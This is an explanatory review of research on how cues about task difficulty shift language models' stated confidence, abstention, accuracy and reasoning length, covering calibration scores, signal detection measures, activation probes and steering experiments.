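# How Cues About Task Difficulty Change the Uncertainty Language Models State and Act On

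## What a model knows, what it says and what it does

Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer questions and can also state their confidence in an answer when asked, usually as a percentage. People use these statements to decide which answers to check, and developers use related signals to decide which questions a model should decline or pass to a person. Both uses assume that a model's expressed confidence tracks its chance of being right. It does to some extent, but it also changes with the wording around the question, especially words about how hard the question is.

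A user might ask a model an obscure question, such as which US state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, then ask it again in a fresh conversation with the sentence "The next question is very hard" in front. The added sentence gives no information about rodeo, but the two replies could still differ in three ways. The model might answer correctly in only one conversation. It might give the same answer in both but state 70% confidence without the added sentence and 40% with it. Or it might act differently, by refusing to guess, hedging, reasoning for three times as long or switching to another answer.

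The added sentence is an example of a *difficulty cue*, which is anything in the prompt or the training data that suggests how likely the model is to succeed without helping it find the answer. The *cue effect* is the change in stated confidence or behaviour on identical questions when only the cue changes. Researchers need to measure accuracy, stated confidence and behaviour separately, because one often changes without the others.

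*Underlying accuracy*, the working measure of what a model knows, is the share of questions it gets right when it must answer and no cue is present. The model must answer because, if it may decline, it can skip questions it would have got right. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, 1,000 factual questions with four options each, and it got 63.7% right. When they added a fifth option for declining and a warning to be careful, it got 30.0% right, less than half its score when it had to answer, got 13.4% wrong and declined the rest. Grading errors can also distort the measure. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, compared an automatic grader with 1,200 human judgements and found that it missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's because it failed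 on answers inside longer sentences. With such a grader, a cue that only makes a model wordier would appear to make it less accurate.

*Stated confidence* is the probability or verbal degree of certainty that a model reports for its answer. Researchers ask for a number from 0 to 100 or a phrase from a scale; Kumaran and colleagues used ten steps from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Stated confidence differs from token probability, which is the probability the network assigns to the words of its answer and which outsiders can read only when the developer exposes it. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) compares four such measures on the same conversations with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. As the user kept talking, stated confidence fell, the token probability of the answer often rose, and the model's rating of its answer as true or false barely changed unless the user pushed a wrong answer. Readers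 therefore need to know which measure was used to interpret a claim that a prompt "lowers confidence".

*Behavioural uncertainty* is uncertainty that a model shows through its actions: declining to answer (*abstention*), hedging, giving up, changing an answer, or spending more reasoning. Some of these signs are easy to count. Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, measured how unstable answers were by rewording each problem in seven ways that kept its meaning and computing how many of the 21 pairs of answers agreed. They also recorded solution length, but cautioned that a long solution may mean the model is wordy rather than unsure.

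### Scoring stated confidence

*Calibration* is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. *Discrimination* is how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, regardless of how confident it is on average. Three scores are used most often in the literature.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration alone. Researchers sort the N answers into bins by stated confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with the share of its answers that are right:

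ECE = Σ (n_bin / N) × |accuracy_bin − confidence_bin|

It is the average distance between the confidence a model reports and how often it is right, with 0 as the best value.

The Brier score takes each answer separately, with p for the stated confidence and y equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)²

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability a model reports and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Poor calibration and poor discrimination both raise it. A model that always reports 50% scores 0.25.

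AUROC measures discrimination alone:

AUROC = P(p_right > p_wrong) + ½ × P(p_right = p_wrong)

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means confidence separates right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, and 1 means it separates them perfectly. As described in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026), the curve plots the share of right answers above each confidence cut-off against the share of wrong answers above it.

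Cacioli uses two imaginary models to show how far the scores can disagree. Model A reports 90% on every answer and is right 90% of the time. Model B is right 80% of the time, and reports 95% when it is right and 60% when it is wrong. Putting those figures into the formulas gives:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 80% |
| ECE | 0 | 0.16 |
| Brier score | 0.09 | 0.074 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |

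Although model A is perfectly calibrated, its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check. Model B's confidence picks out every error, and its poor calibration is easy to fix by rescaling all the confidence values. Because rescaling doesn't change the order of the values, it preserves model B's usefulness but can't make model A useful. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, largely fixed the calibration of a chat-trained model by adjusting a single number.

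Good scores can also mislead. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) simulated a confidence score that depends only on the difficulty of the question and ignores the answer. It reached an ECE of 0.01, a Brier score of 0.17 and an AUROC of 0.83. On questions of mixed difficulty, a model can therefore score well by separating easy questions from hard ones, without assessing its own answers. All three scores also depend on the question set. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) examines one example, the hard-easy effect, in which models are overconfident on hard sets and underconfident on easy ones.

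AUROC can also measure how well confidence predicts a model's later decision to keep its answer. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer and state their confidence, then asked them whether to commit to the answer or replace it with "I don't know". In four models without extended reasoning, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones weakly, with an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.68. When confidence was stated on a verbal scale, its AUROC was higher for the later decision than for correctness in every case, by 0.05 to 0.26. Token probabilities showed no consistent advantage of this kind. Stated confidence may therefore reflect a model's readiness to stand by an answer more than its estimate of whether the answer is correct. This is one reason to expect that statements about difficulty can change stated confidence without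 changing accuracy.

### Threshold and discrimination

A model that may abstain needs an *answering threshold*, a level of confidence above which it answers and below which it declines. The right level depends on the stakes. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs λ points and an abstention earns nothing. Answering at confidence p then brings p − (1 − p)λ on average, which is at least zero when

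p ≥ λ / (1 + λ)

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) derived how confident a model should be before it answers rather than abstains, given the penalty for a wrong answer. The threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9. They then varied the penalty in the prompt from 0.1 to 100, and neither the models' stated confidence nor their rate of abstention changed much. So models do have something like a threshold, but we shouldn't assume that it matches the one the penalty implies.

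When a cue makes a model abstain more, the threshold may have risen, or the model may have become worse at telling its good answers from its bad ones. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, separates the two possibilities. Let H be the share of questions the model answers among those it would get right, and F the share it answers among those it would get wrong. Then

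d′ = z(H) − z(F)  and  c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. The quantity d′ measures discrimination. The quantity c locates the threshold, and a positive value means reluctance to answer.

Suppose a model would get 60 of 100 questions right and 40 wrong. Without a cue it answers 48 of the 60 and 16 of the 40, so H is 0.8, F is 0.4, d′ is 1.09 and c is −0.29. With the cue it answers 36 of the 60 and 8 of the 40, so H is 0.6, F is 0.2, d′ is still 1.09 and c is +0.29. Accuracy among the answered questions rises from 75% to 82% only because the model has become more reluctant to answer; it is no better at telling which questions it would get right. If it had answered 36 of the 60 but still answered 16 of the 40, d′ would have fallen to 0.51, meaning that the cue had made it worse at telling them apart.

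Most effects of difficulty cues resemble the pickier model, and there is independent evidence that the threshold can move by itself. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied the decision whether to use an external tool in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*. On one benchmark, the small open models gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had nearly equal balanced accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64. Yet gemma-2-9b rarely called the tool even where it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini called it on most examples, including many where it should not have. Dong and colleagues also steered several models by adding a fixed direction to their internal activations. In Mistral-24B, this raised the rate of tool calls from 37% to 55%, moved c from +0.39 to −0.13, and lowered accuracy by about three points. Across their experiments, steering did not significantly change how well models distinguished examples that needed the tool from those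 that did not.

However, the statistic c cannot show whether a model abstains more because its confidence fell evenly across all questions or because its threshold rose, since either change alone produces exactly the same pattern of abstention. Kumaran and colleagues faced this problem when they steered Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, and moved its abstention rate between 66.5% and 7.0%. They had to measure confidence separately to find the cause. About 67% of the effect came from changed confidence and 26% from a changed rule for acting on it.

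Some changes of wording also alter how a model's confidence ranks its answers. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that criticism, approval and irrelevant text in front of a question all raised stated confidence and weakened its link to token probabilities. A study that finds more abstention under a cue therefore still has to check discrimination, meaning how well the model's uncertainty separates correct answers from incorrect ones.

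### The same questions, with and without the cue

The standard way to test a cue, such as a "hard" label, is a paired design, which keeps the questions identical and varies only the cue. If the labelled and unlabelled questions were different, a difference in results could come from the questions rather than the label. In the full design, the experimenter asks the model each question four times, with and without the cue, and in each case once with abstention forbidden and once with it allowed. The runs that forbid abstention show whether the cue changed accuracy, and they give a stated confidence for every question. The runs that allow abstention show how the cue changed behaviour. The experimenter then calculates the difference the cue made on each question, which removes the large variation from one question to the next, and averages these differences. To estimate the margin of error, the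 experimenter redraws the set of questions at random thousands of times, keeping each question's results together, and measures how much the average varies.

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reports that abstention rose from 20% to 91% after a single added line offered "I abstain" as a reply. The paper also included runs in which the models had to answer, which help distinguish reluctance from ignorance. In those runs, the same models were right on 35% to 61% of the questions, so they had abstained on many that they could have answered.

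In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept the question, the model's answer and the verdict on that answer fixed, and changed only the text before the answer when they measured its token probability. Across five open models and four question sets, the mean token score rose from 0.149 after a bare question to 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. Average AUROC rose from 0.568 to 0.757, with increases in all 20 combinations of model and question set. Since the answers were the same, the context accounts for the whole difference. Their manipulation was not a difficulty cue, but it shows how much apparent confidence can change while accuracy stays the same.

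Any extra sentence in a prompt may affect the model's stated confidence, whatever the sentence means. If irrelevant text raises stated confidence, researchers need to compare a prompt containing "This question is very hard" with one containing a neutral sentence of similar length, as well as with one that has no added sentence. A cue may also change the answer, and then the confidence reports with and without the cue concern different answers. Xia and colleagues handle this by comparing confidence only across prompts that led to equivalent answers. Researchers can also have the model rate one fixed answer under both prompts.

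### Cues and hints

Some additions to a prompt should change confidence a great deal, because they help the model find the answer. For example, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic added an extra output to a model with 52 billion parameters and trained it to predict, from the question alone, the chance that the model would answer correctly. For the training targets, they sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and recorded the share that were correct. For the question about the rodeo hall of fame, the predicted chance was 18%. Putting a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question raised it to 78%. The training had used only questions without articles, so the skill generalized to prompts that included them.

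The pattern held on larger sets. Relevant articles raised the average score on trivia questions, and short articles raised it more than long ones, presumably because the answer is easier to find in them. On mathematical word problems, the score generally rose as the researchers revealed more of a correct worked solution. Solutions that led to a wrong answer produced lower scores than correct ones, although they still partly fooled the model. Solutions to a different problem lowered the score. This drop is harder to judge than the other results, because it is justified only if the unrelated solution makes the model fail more often. Testing that would require forcing the model to answer both with and without the unrelated solution.

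A rise from 18% to 78% is appropriate because the article contains the answer, but it doesn't show that the model was inspecting its own knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues recognized that the score might instead reflect how hard a question is for anyone. They tested this with two models of similar ability but different training data, using trivia questions that only one of the two got right. Model A's average score was 0.463 on the questions only it got right and 0.408 on those only model B got right. Model B's averages were 0.477 on its own questions and 0.409 on A's. Each model's average was about six points higher on the questions it got right, so the score reflected some self-knowledge, though not much.

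Unlike a difficulty cue, a *hint* in this sense gives the model material for solving the problem. Tran made a similar distinction in conversation, separating a user's pressure from any answer the user supplies. Of 81 questions that Qwen2.5-7B had answered wrong twice, further re-asking corrected two, while supplying the correct answer corrected between 75% and 95%, depending on the phrasing. Real prompts often mix hints and cues. "This one is hard, so check each step" contains a cue and some advice that may help. If forced accuracy rises, the sentence was partly a hint, and higher confidence is justified.

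### How far a cue should move confidence

A cue that doesn't help a model find the answer may still be evidence about its chance of getting the answer right. If people who know the material have marked a question as hard, a sensible reader becomes less sure of their answer. So a shift in confidence can be justified even when accuracy stays the same, and judging it requires a standard for how large the shift should be.

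Probability theory provides one, and it is simplest in odds, the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

likelihood ratio = P(cue | right, question) / P(cue | wrong, question)

Suppose a model's confidence is 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1, and a "hard" label is half as common on questions the model gets right as on questions it gets wrong. Seeing the label should then halve the odds to 2 to 1, which lowers confidence to 0.67. Counting gives the same result. Of 100 questions on which 0.8 is the correct confidence, the model gets 80 right and 20 wrong. If 20% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones carry the label, then 16 right ones and 8 wrong ones carry it, and 16 out of 24 is 67%. Of the 76 questions without the label, the model gets 64 right, or 84%, so the absence of the label should raise confidence. A model that drops to 0.67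 when it sees the label but stays at 0.8 when it doesn't will be underconfident on average.

With the same ratio, confidence of 0.95 should fall only to 0.90, while confidence of 0.5 should fall to 0.33. Subtracting 20 points from every confidence score is therefore wrong, even when the average reduction is about right. Multiplying all the odds by one factor also keeps the answers in the same order, so a correct reaction to a label that appears on every question lowers average confidence without changing AUROC.

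In the two conditional probabilities, "question" means a question that looks, to this model, like the one it is answering. Someone who calls a competition problem hard has usually noticed the same things that the model can detect: the length, the topic, the lack of an obvious method. If the model's 0.8 already accounts for these, then among problems that look like this one, the label is as common on those the model gets right as on those it gets wrong. The ratio is then 1, and confidence should stay at 0.8, because lowering it would count the same evidence twice. The ratio also approaches 1 when the label describes how hard the problem is for others. Bao and colleagues define a problem's difficulty as the share of a reference group of models that fail on it, which can be high even for a problem that one particular model solves every time.

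When a paired design attaches "very hard" to every question, the label is no evidence of difficulty, and a well-calibrated model that lowers its confidence in response becomes worse calibrated. But the prompt doesn't reveal that the label is uninformative, and in ordinary text such a label may well deserve some weight. The experiment therefore measures how easily a cue moves the model. Testing whether the movement is reasonable requires a cue whose informativeness the experimenter knows and the prompt states. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, ran such a test on a different task, judging whether a person or an AI wrote a text. The prompt stated how common each kind was, and Laubrock compared the resulting shift in each model's log-odds with the shift that the stated figure implied. Base models, which have had no training as assistants, shifted too little, while most of the versions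 with that training shifted too far.

The calculation also limits how a difficulty cue should change behaviour. The cue gives no information about the penalty for a wrong answer, so it is no reason to move the answering threshold. With a penalty of 3, the threshold is 0.75, so a cue that justifies lowering confidence from 0.8 to 0.67 also justifies abstaining. With a penalty of 1, the threshold is 0.5, and the model should still answer because both values are above it.

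## How models register difficulty, and how loosely confidence follows it

How much a "hard" label should lower a model's confidence depends on what the model has already inferred from the question. Even without a label, the model has three sources of evidence about difficulty: the question's surface features, its own attempt at an answer, and an internal estimate of how hard such questions are.

Surface features such as length, vocabulary and layout sometimes predict success quite well. In *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026), which concerns translating mathematical text into a formal language, length, ellipses and references to figures changed the pass rate by 10 to 16 percentage points before any mathematical structure was considered. By contrast, Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, found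 that five simple measurements, including the number of words and of numerals, explained only about 4% of the variation in difficulty among programming problems and 8% among mathematics problems.

A model's early reasoning contains some information about whether that attempt will succeed, beyond how hard the question is. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) studied a small model that runs the same layers several times for each token (word piece). A classifier used the model's internal activations over the first 48 tokens of reasoning on logic puzzles to predict whether the eventual answer would be right. It achieved an AUROC of 0.758, where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.515 for token probabilities. On 1,164 further puzzles, however, token probabilities combined with simple facts about the question did about as well as the classifier, so the classifier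 may have been detecting hard questions. To hold difficulty constant, Kirin also compared a right and a wrong answer to the same question, and the classifier scored the right one higher in 74% of 73 pairs.

### Reading difficulty from activations

An internal estimate of difficulty doesn't appear in the model's text, so researchers look for it with *linear probes*. A probe is a simple formula that tries to predict a property of the question from the model's activations, the numbers that its layers compute while processing the text. Training one takes four steps:

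1. Collect questions with known difficulty scores.
2. Feed each question to the model, stop before it writes anything, and record the activations at one layer as a list of numbers **h**, often several thousand long.
3. Find the weights **w** and the constant b for which ŷ = **w** · **h** + b comes closest to the known scores, usually by minimizing the average squared error.
4. Predict the difficulty of questions left out of the training and compare the predictions with the true scores.

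Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained probes to predict problem difficulty from the internal states of 60 open models. They used 500 questions from each of two mathematics sets, and also tested programming problems. They trained a separate probe for each layer and each token position after the question, using 80% of the questions for training and the rest for testing, and repeated this five times with a different fifth held out each time. They scored the probes by Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the predicted and true difficulty orders match exactly and 0 when they are unrelated.

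On problems from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC), with difficulty scores calculated from students' results, the best probe reached 0.88. On programming problems rated from human contests, the best probe reached 0.81. Model size mattered little on the AMC problems, where probes reached about 0.82 in small models and 0.89 in large ones. These figures are slightly inflated because they come from the best of many layers and positions, but they are much too far above zero for that selection to explain.

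The best probe reached only 0.58 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems whose difficulty scores come from the success rates of language models. This lower result doesn't show whether models register human difficulty better than their own, because the set with human difficulty scores contains different questions and the GSM8K scores describe how other models performed.

In a follow-up, *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) had each model attempt the same AMC problems repeatedly. They trained one probe to predict difficulty for humans and another to predict the model's own success rate. They also tried to predict both from word frequencies instead of activations. The table gives the rank correlations for two models, one of them at three settings of reasoning effort.

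| | Human difficulty: probe | Human difficulty: words only | Own success: probe | Own success: words only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low effort | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium effort | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high effort | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

Human difficulty is easier to read from the activations than the model's own success rate in every case, and the gap widens as the model reasons more. Part of the widening may come from how the success rate was measured. Lugoloobi and colleagues estimated it for GPT-OSS-20B from five attempts per question. When a model solves most questions, many of them tie at five out of five, which lowers any correlation with the success rate. But they made 50 attempts per question with the Qwen models, and the gap was still large.

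The activations do contain some information specific to the model. At every level of effort, the probe predicted GPT-OSS-20B's failures better than the human difficulty scores did. This agrees with the earlier finding by Kadavath and colleagues that their trained scores reflected some self-knowledge as well as general difficulty.

The result also suggests that a model's activations already contain most of the information in a "hard" label on a competition problem. If the label still lowers stated confidence a lot, the model may be counting the same evidence twice, or it may not have used its internal estimate of difficulty when stating its confidence.

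### Pushing a model towards "easy"

The weights of a probe also define a direction in activation space, from easy to hard. Lugoloobi and Russell used it to steer Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, while it worked on the 500 problems of the MATH500 benchmark. They added multiples of the direction to the activations, from −3 (towards "easy") to +3 (towards "hard"). Pushing towards "easy" shortened answers and raised accuracy in every band of predicted difficulty, most clearly at −3. Pushing towards "hard" lengthened answers and lowered accuracy on medium and hard problems, except that accuracy on hard problems rose at +1.

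Lugoloobi and Russell give an example problem about positive numbers whose first, second and third powers have given sums. Without steering, the model repeated a fragment of a word until it reached the length limit. With steering at −3, it wrote a short solution that mentioned Python code and reached the right answer, 64. Lugoloobi and Russell saw the same switch towards code on most problems.

If a shift in a model's internal difficulty estimate can change how many problems it solves, then a written cue that causes the same shift could too. We therefore can't assume that a cue changes only how sure a model sounds and leaves its accuracy the same.

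Still, the experiment is weak evidence for a general effect of difficulty on ability. It used one small model and pushed on the activations directly, so it didn't test whether the words "this is very hard" have a similar effect. The model also tended to get stuck repeating itself. Any push that broke the loop would have raised accuracy and shortened the answers, even if it had nothing to do with difficulty. A comparison with random pushes of the same size would have helped rule this out, but Lugoloobi and Russell don't report one.

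In *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models*, Lee, Yin and colleagues (2025) also tried to change a model's internal estimate of difficulty. They adjusted attention heads, the components of a layer that move information between tokens. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, they found four heads that responded more to easy problems and four that responded more to hard ones. When they reduced the "easy" heads to a tenth of their strength and doubled the "hard" ones, the probe's estimate for the easiest problems rose from 2.7 to 3.8. The model's answers to those problems also became 14.5% shorter, which Lee and colleagues interpret as giving up early.

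Their later checks weaken this explanation. When they measured the change with a probe trained on separate data, the estimated difficulty in the Qwen model fell slightly instead of rising. In one set of controls, moving Qwen towards "hard" lengthened its answers by 36 tokens compared with altering other heads of similar strength. The same kind of intervention shortened answers by 101 tokens in a DeepSeek model and lengthened them by 289 in a Llama model. These results are too inconsistent to establish that a model gives up because its internal estimate of difficulty has risen.

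### Why a readable direction need not be a cause

Gjølbye and colleagues ran the controls that Lugoloobi and Russell lacked, but they measured a different outcome. They treated a model's activations during reasoning as a path, with one point for every tenth token, and measured its directness, which is the distance from start to end divided by the length of the path. They adjusted for the length of the reasoning because longer paths are less direct for purely geometric reasons. After the adjustment, harder problems tended to produce more direct paths. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, the rank correlation between difficulty and adjusted directness on programming problems was 0.48 at one middle layer.

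The researchers then tested whether the difficulty direction was responsible for the correlation between difficulty and directness. First they removed the direction from the recorded activations, repeating the procedure until a new probe could barely predict difficulty. On programming problems, three rounds cut the share of variation in difficulty that a probe could explain from 21.5% to 1.2%, but the correlation stayed at 0.48. On mathematics problems, it stayed at 0.17 after six rounds.

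This erasure test is weaker evidence than it sounds. The model has 3,584 activation values at each layer, so deleting a handful of directions from a recorded path will rarely change its overall shape. The test also can't show how the model would have behaved without those directions, because the reasoning had already taken place. Gjølbye and colleagues ran a more informative experiment in which they pushed the activations during reasoning, using nine strengths and three kinds of direction: the difficulty direction, a random one and one perpendicular to the difficulty direction. The results were statistically indistinguishable, and the average length of the reasoning stayed within 5% throughout.

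A probe can succeed without finding anything the model uses, because it can pick up anything that correlates with the labels. If most geometry problems in a set are hard and most arithmetic problems are easy, a direction that separates geometry from arithmetic will predict difficulty. But pushing along that direction might only make later layers process a problem as more geometrical. This is a serious possibility because vocabulary alone reached a correlation of 0.74 with human difficulty in the word-frequency results. Kirin tried and failed to improve the looped model's answers by steering along probe directions, and compares the signal to a fuel gauge, whose reading can be changed without adding fuel.

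The Qwen and DeepSeek results don't strictly contradict each other. Lugoloobi and Russell measured accuracy in a model without long reasoning, while Gjølbye and colleagues measured path shape and length in a model trained to reason at length. But the better-controlled experiment found no effect, so it's hard to treat the accuracy gain as a general effect of making a model register problems as easier.

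### From the internal signal to the stated number

A model's internal estimate of whether it is right helps users only if its stated confidence reflects that estimate. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the internal direction that best predicts whether an answer is right with the one that best predicts the confidence the model reports. Their cosine similarity was below 0.04 (1 means identical directions, 0 perpendicular and −1 opposite). When the models solved a problem and rated their confidence in the same reply, the similarity fell from 0.26 to −0.63. Using the accuracy signal to steer the stated confidence improved calibration by a factor of four to seven.

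The angle between two directions is only indirect evidence, since activations along perpendicular directions can rise and fall together. The improvement from steering is more convincing because it shows that the models had usable information about their accuracy that their stated confidence did not reflect.

The amount of usable information varies. Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma 3 27B's activations just before the answer separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.59, even though the same activations predicted stated confidence well beyond what token probabilities could explain. A prompt that drew on so weak a signal could not have made the model's confidence a good guide to its errors.

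Kumaran found internal evidence that stated confidence reflects how ready the model is to stand by its answer. The model's internal state just after answering predicted whether it would later withdraw the answer, even though the prompt had not yet mentioned that option. The part of this state that predicted withdrawal was roughly perpendicular to the part that predicted correctness. In Gemma 4, shifting activations along a direction specific to stated confidence changed how often the model abstained.

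### Asking the model how hard a problem is

Users can also ask for a difficulty rating directly. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) tested 38 models on 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, each with one verified answer. In a separate conversation, every model rated each problem's difficulty from 1 to 10, with instructions not to solve it, so the rating couldn't draw on a full attempt. The correlation between a model's rating and its accuracy was only −0.185. It may be weak partly because models use the scale differently.

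Akimitsu also gave the models a second version of each problem that included a *red herring*, an irrelevant passage that didn't change the answer and was typically 37 words long. Accuracy fell by 12.3 percentage points on average. The table groups model-problem pairs by the model's rating of the version without the red herring.

| Model's rating | Accuracy, clean version | Accuracy, red herring | Loss in points | Never solved in clean version |
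|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0–4.0 | 66.6% | 49.0% | 17.6 | 14.2% |
| 4.2–6.5 | 67.7% | 53.4% | 14.3 | 12.8% |
| 6.6–7.5 | 59.4% | 49.1% | 10.2 | 20.4% |
| 7.6–9.5 | 38.1% | 32.0% | 6.1 | 42.3% |

The models' difficulty ratings identified the hardest problems but were almost useless below that level. The models were no more likely to correctly answer a problem they rated 2 than one they rated 6. The red herring did the most damage on problems the models had rated easy, which a user would probably check least.

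The headline figures exaggerate that second pattern, because a model that never solves a problem can't do worse when the red herring appears. Such cases are three times as common among the problems rated hardest as among those rated easiest. Over all pairs, each extra point of rated difficulty reduced the loss by 1.8 percentage points. The reduction was 1.4 points without the never-solved pairs and 0.9 when Akimitsu kept only the pairs that the model had solved at least half the time, so the pattern weakened but kept its direction.

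The models' difficulty ratings also didn't reflect the 12-point loss of accuracy. On average, the models rated the versions with a red herring 0.18 points easier. That difference could be chance (p = 0.071), but the margin of error almost rules out a rise in rated difficulty large enough to match the loss. A red herring makes the problem itself harder to solve, so it isn't a difficulty cue. It shows the reverse case, in which accuracy changes but the model's assessment doesn't change to match.

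Ratings are a better guide to how other models will perform. Bao and colleagues compared several signals with the share of other models that failed on each problem, using 500 problems from each of two mathematics sets, HARP and the AMC set from Lugoloobi and Russell. The table gives average rank correlations, with each signal arranged so that higher values mean more uncertainty or difficulty.

| Signal | HARP | AMC |
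|---|---|---|
| Instability of answers across rewordings | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Spread of answers across repeated attempts | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Length of the solution | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| Self-rated difficulty, 1 to 5 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| Stated chance of being wrong | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| Verbal uncertainty, five phrases | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| Average uncertainty over the next token | 0.24 | 0.26 |

Instability, spread and length, which come from attempting the problem, did better than the three ratings the model gives when asked. Average next-token uncertainty also comes from the attempt but did worst on both sets. The ranking is approximate because Bao and colleagues measured some signals on four models and others on eight. Comparisons with the economics exam are even rougher, since the questions and models differ. Still, if self-ratings track other models' failures moderately well but a model's own success poorly,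 that would fit the probe results, in which general difficulty was easier to read than the model's own chance of success.

Instability and solution length also tracked difficulty on problems that the model got right. On those problems, their average correlations with other models' failures were 0.49 and 0.54, respectively, compared with only 0.18 and 0.21 on problems it got wrong. A model may therefore write more and vary its answers because a problem is generally hard, even when the model is likely to solve it. Someone who uses these signs to predict its errors will be too pessimistic about such problems.

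### Reasoning length

Length is the easiest of these signs to measure, and people often take a long chain of reasoning as evidence that the model found a problem hard. Over ordinary ranges of difficulty, they are often right. In *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, Su, Healey and colleagues (2025) sampled ten solutions per problem from two 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning models. On the MATH benchmark, one of them, DeepScaler-1.5B-Preview, averaged 2,460 tokens for right answers and 6,106 for wrong ones. Even when it solved a problem all ten times, it wrote more if the other model sometimes failed that problem (2,833 tokens against 1,691).

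The pattern did not hold on the hardest problems. Both models wrote less on problems that neither solved in ten attempts than on problems that only DeepSeek-1.5B-Distill failed to solve. DeepScaler wrote 5,846 tokens on the first group and 6,646 on the second, while the DeepSeek model wrote 6,500 and 7,387. Su and colleagues call this underthinking and suggest that the models either fail to detect the added difficulty or lack the knowledge to respond to it. Their limit of about 8,000 tokens per answer cut off the longest attempts, which makes lengths on hard problems difficult to compare.

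*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports a clearer reversal in larger models of the time, including DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. As puzzles grew more complex, the models used more tokens up to a threshold that differed by model. Beyond that threshold, they failed and used fewer tokens, although they were well below their length limits. This decline isn't universal. In *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), average output rose from roughly 4,000–11,000 tokens on trivial puzzles to 20,000–61,000 on the hardest, while GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.8% to 5.7% and Qwen3 235B's fell from 69.5% to zero. So a model may either cut its reasoning short or keep going on problems it has almost no chance of solving.

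Reasoning length can also follow something other than a problem's difficulty. *Performative Thinking?* (2025) tested models on mazes and found that length seemed to follow complexity when the mazes resembled the training examples, but the relationship disappeared for unfamiliar kinds. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning length followed how difficult problems are for humans, even when the model solved them reliably. Long reasoning from that model is therefore better evidence that students would struggle than that the model will fail.

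This makes length a poor measure of a cue effect on its own. If a "hard" label shortens the reasoning, the model may have given up sooner or avoided unnecessary steps, and only accuracy can separate the two. Accuracy should be checked on questions the model solves on only some attempts. In *To Think or Not to Think* (2026), accuracy on such questions peaked when the reasoning was close to the average length of the model's correct solutions, or slightly shorter, and fell when the reasoning was longer or shorter than that. On easy questions accuracy stayed high at almost any length, and on the hardest it stayed low, so a cue could change length substantially on either without changing accuracy.

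## Difficulty statements, numbers and past results in the prompt

The most direct test of a difficulty cue would put "This is easy" or "This is PhD-level" before the same questions and measure accuracy, stated confidence and reasoning length. No published experiment of any size appears to have done this. The evidence on explicit cues is therefore indirect. It comes from prompts that combine a difficulty label with an instruction, suggest a number, use demanding phrasing or include records of past results.

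### Labels and pass rates

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) came closest to testing a difficulty label in *Think How to Think*. They wrote the first sentence of a reasoning model's reply, either "This is a simple question, let's think quickly" or "It seems difficult, let's think thoroughly", and let the model continue. They tried both openings on easy and hard problems, so the label was sometimes false. The openings shortened the reasoning much more than a reminder in the prompt did, especially when the label was true.

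However, "let's think quickly" might shorten the reasoning even without a mention of difficulty. The sentence also appeared in the model's own reply, so the model may treat it as its own conclusion rather than the user's claim. Liu and colleagues didn't ask the models how confident they were.

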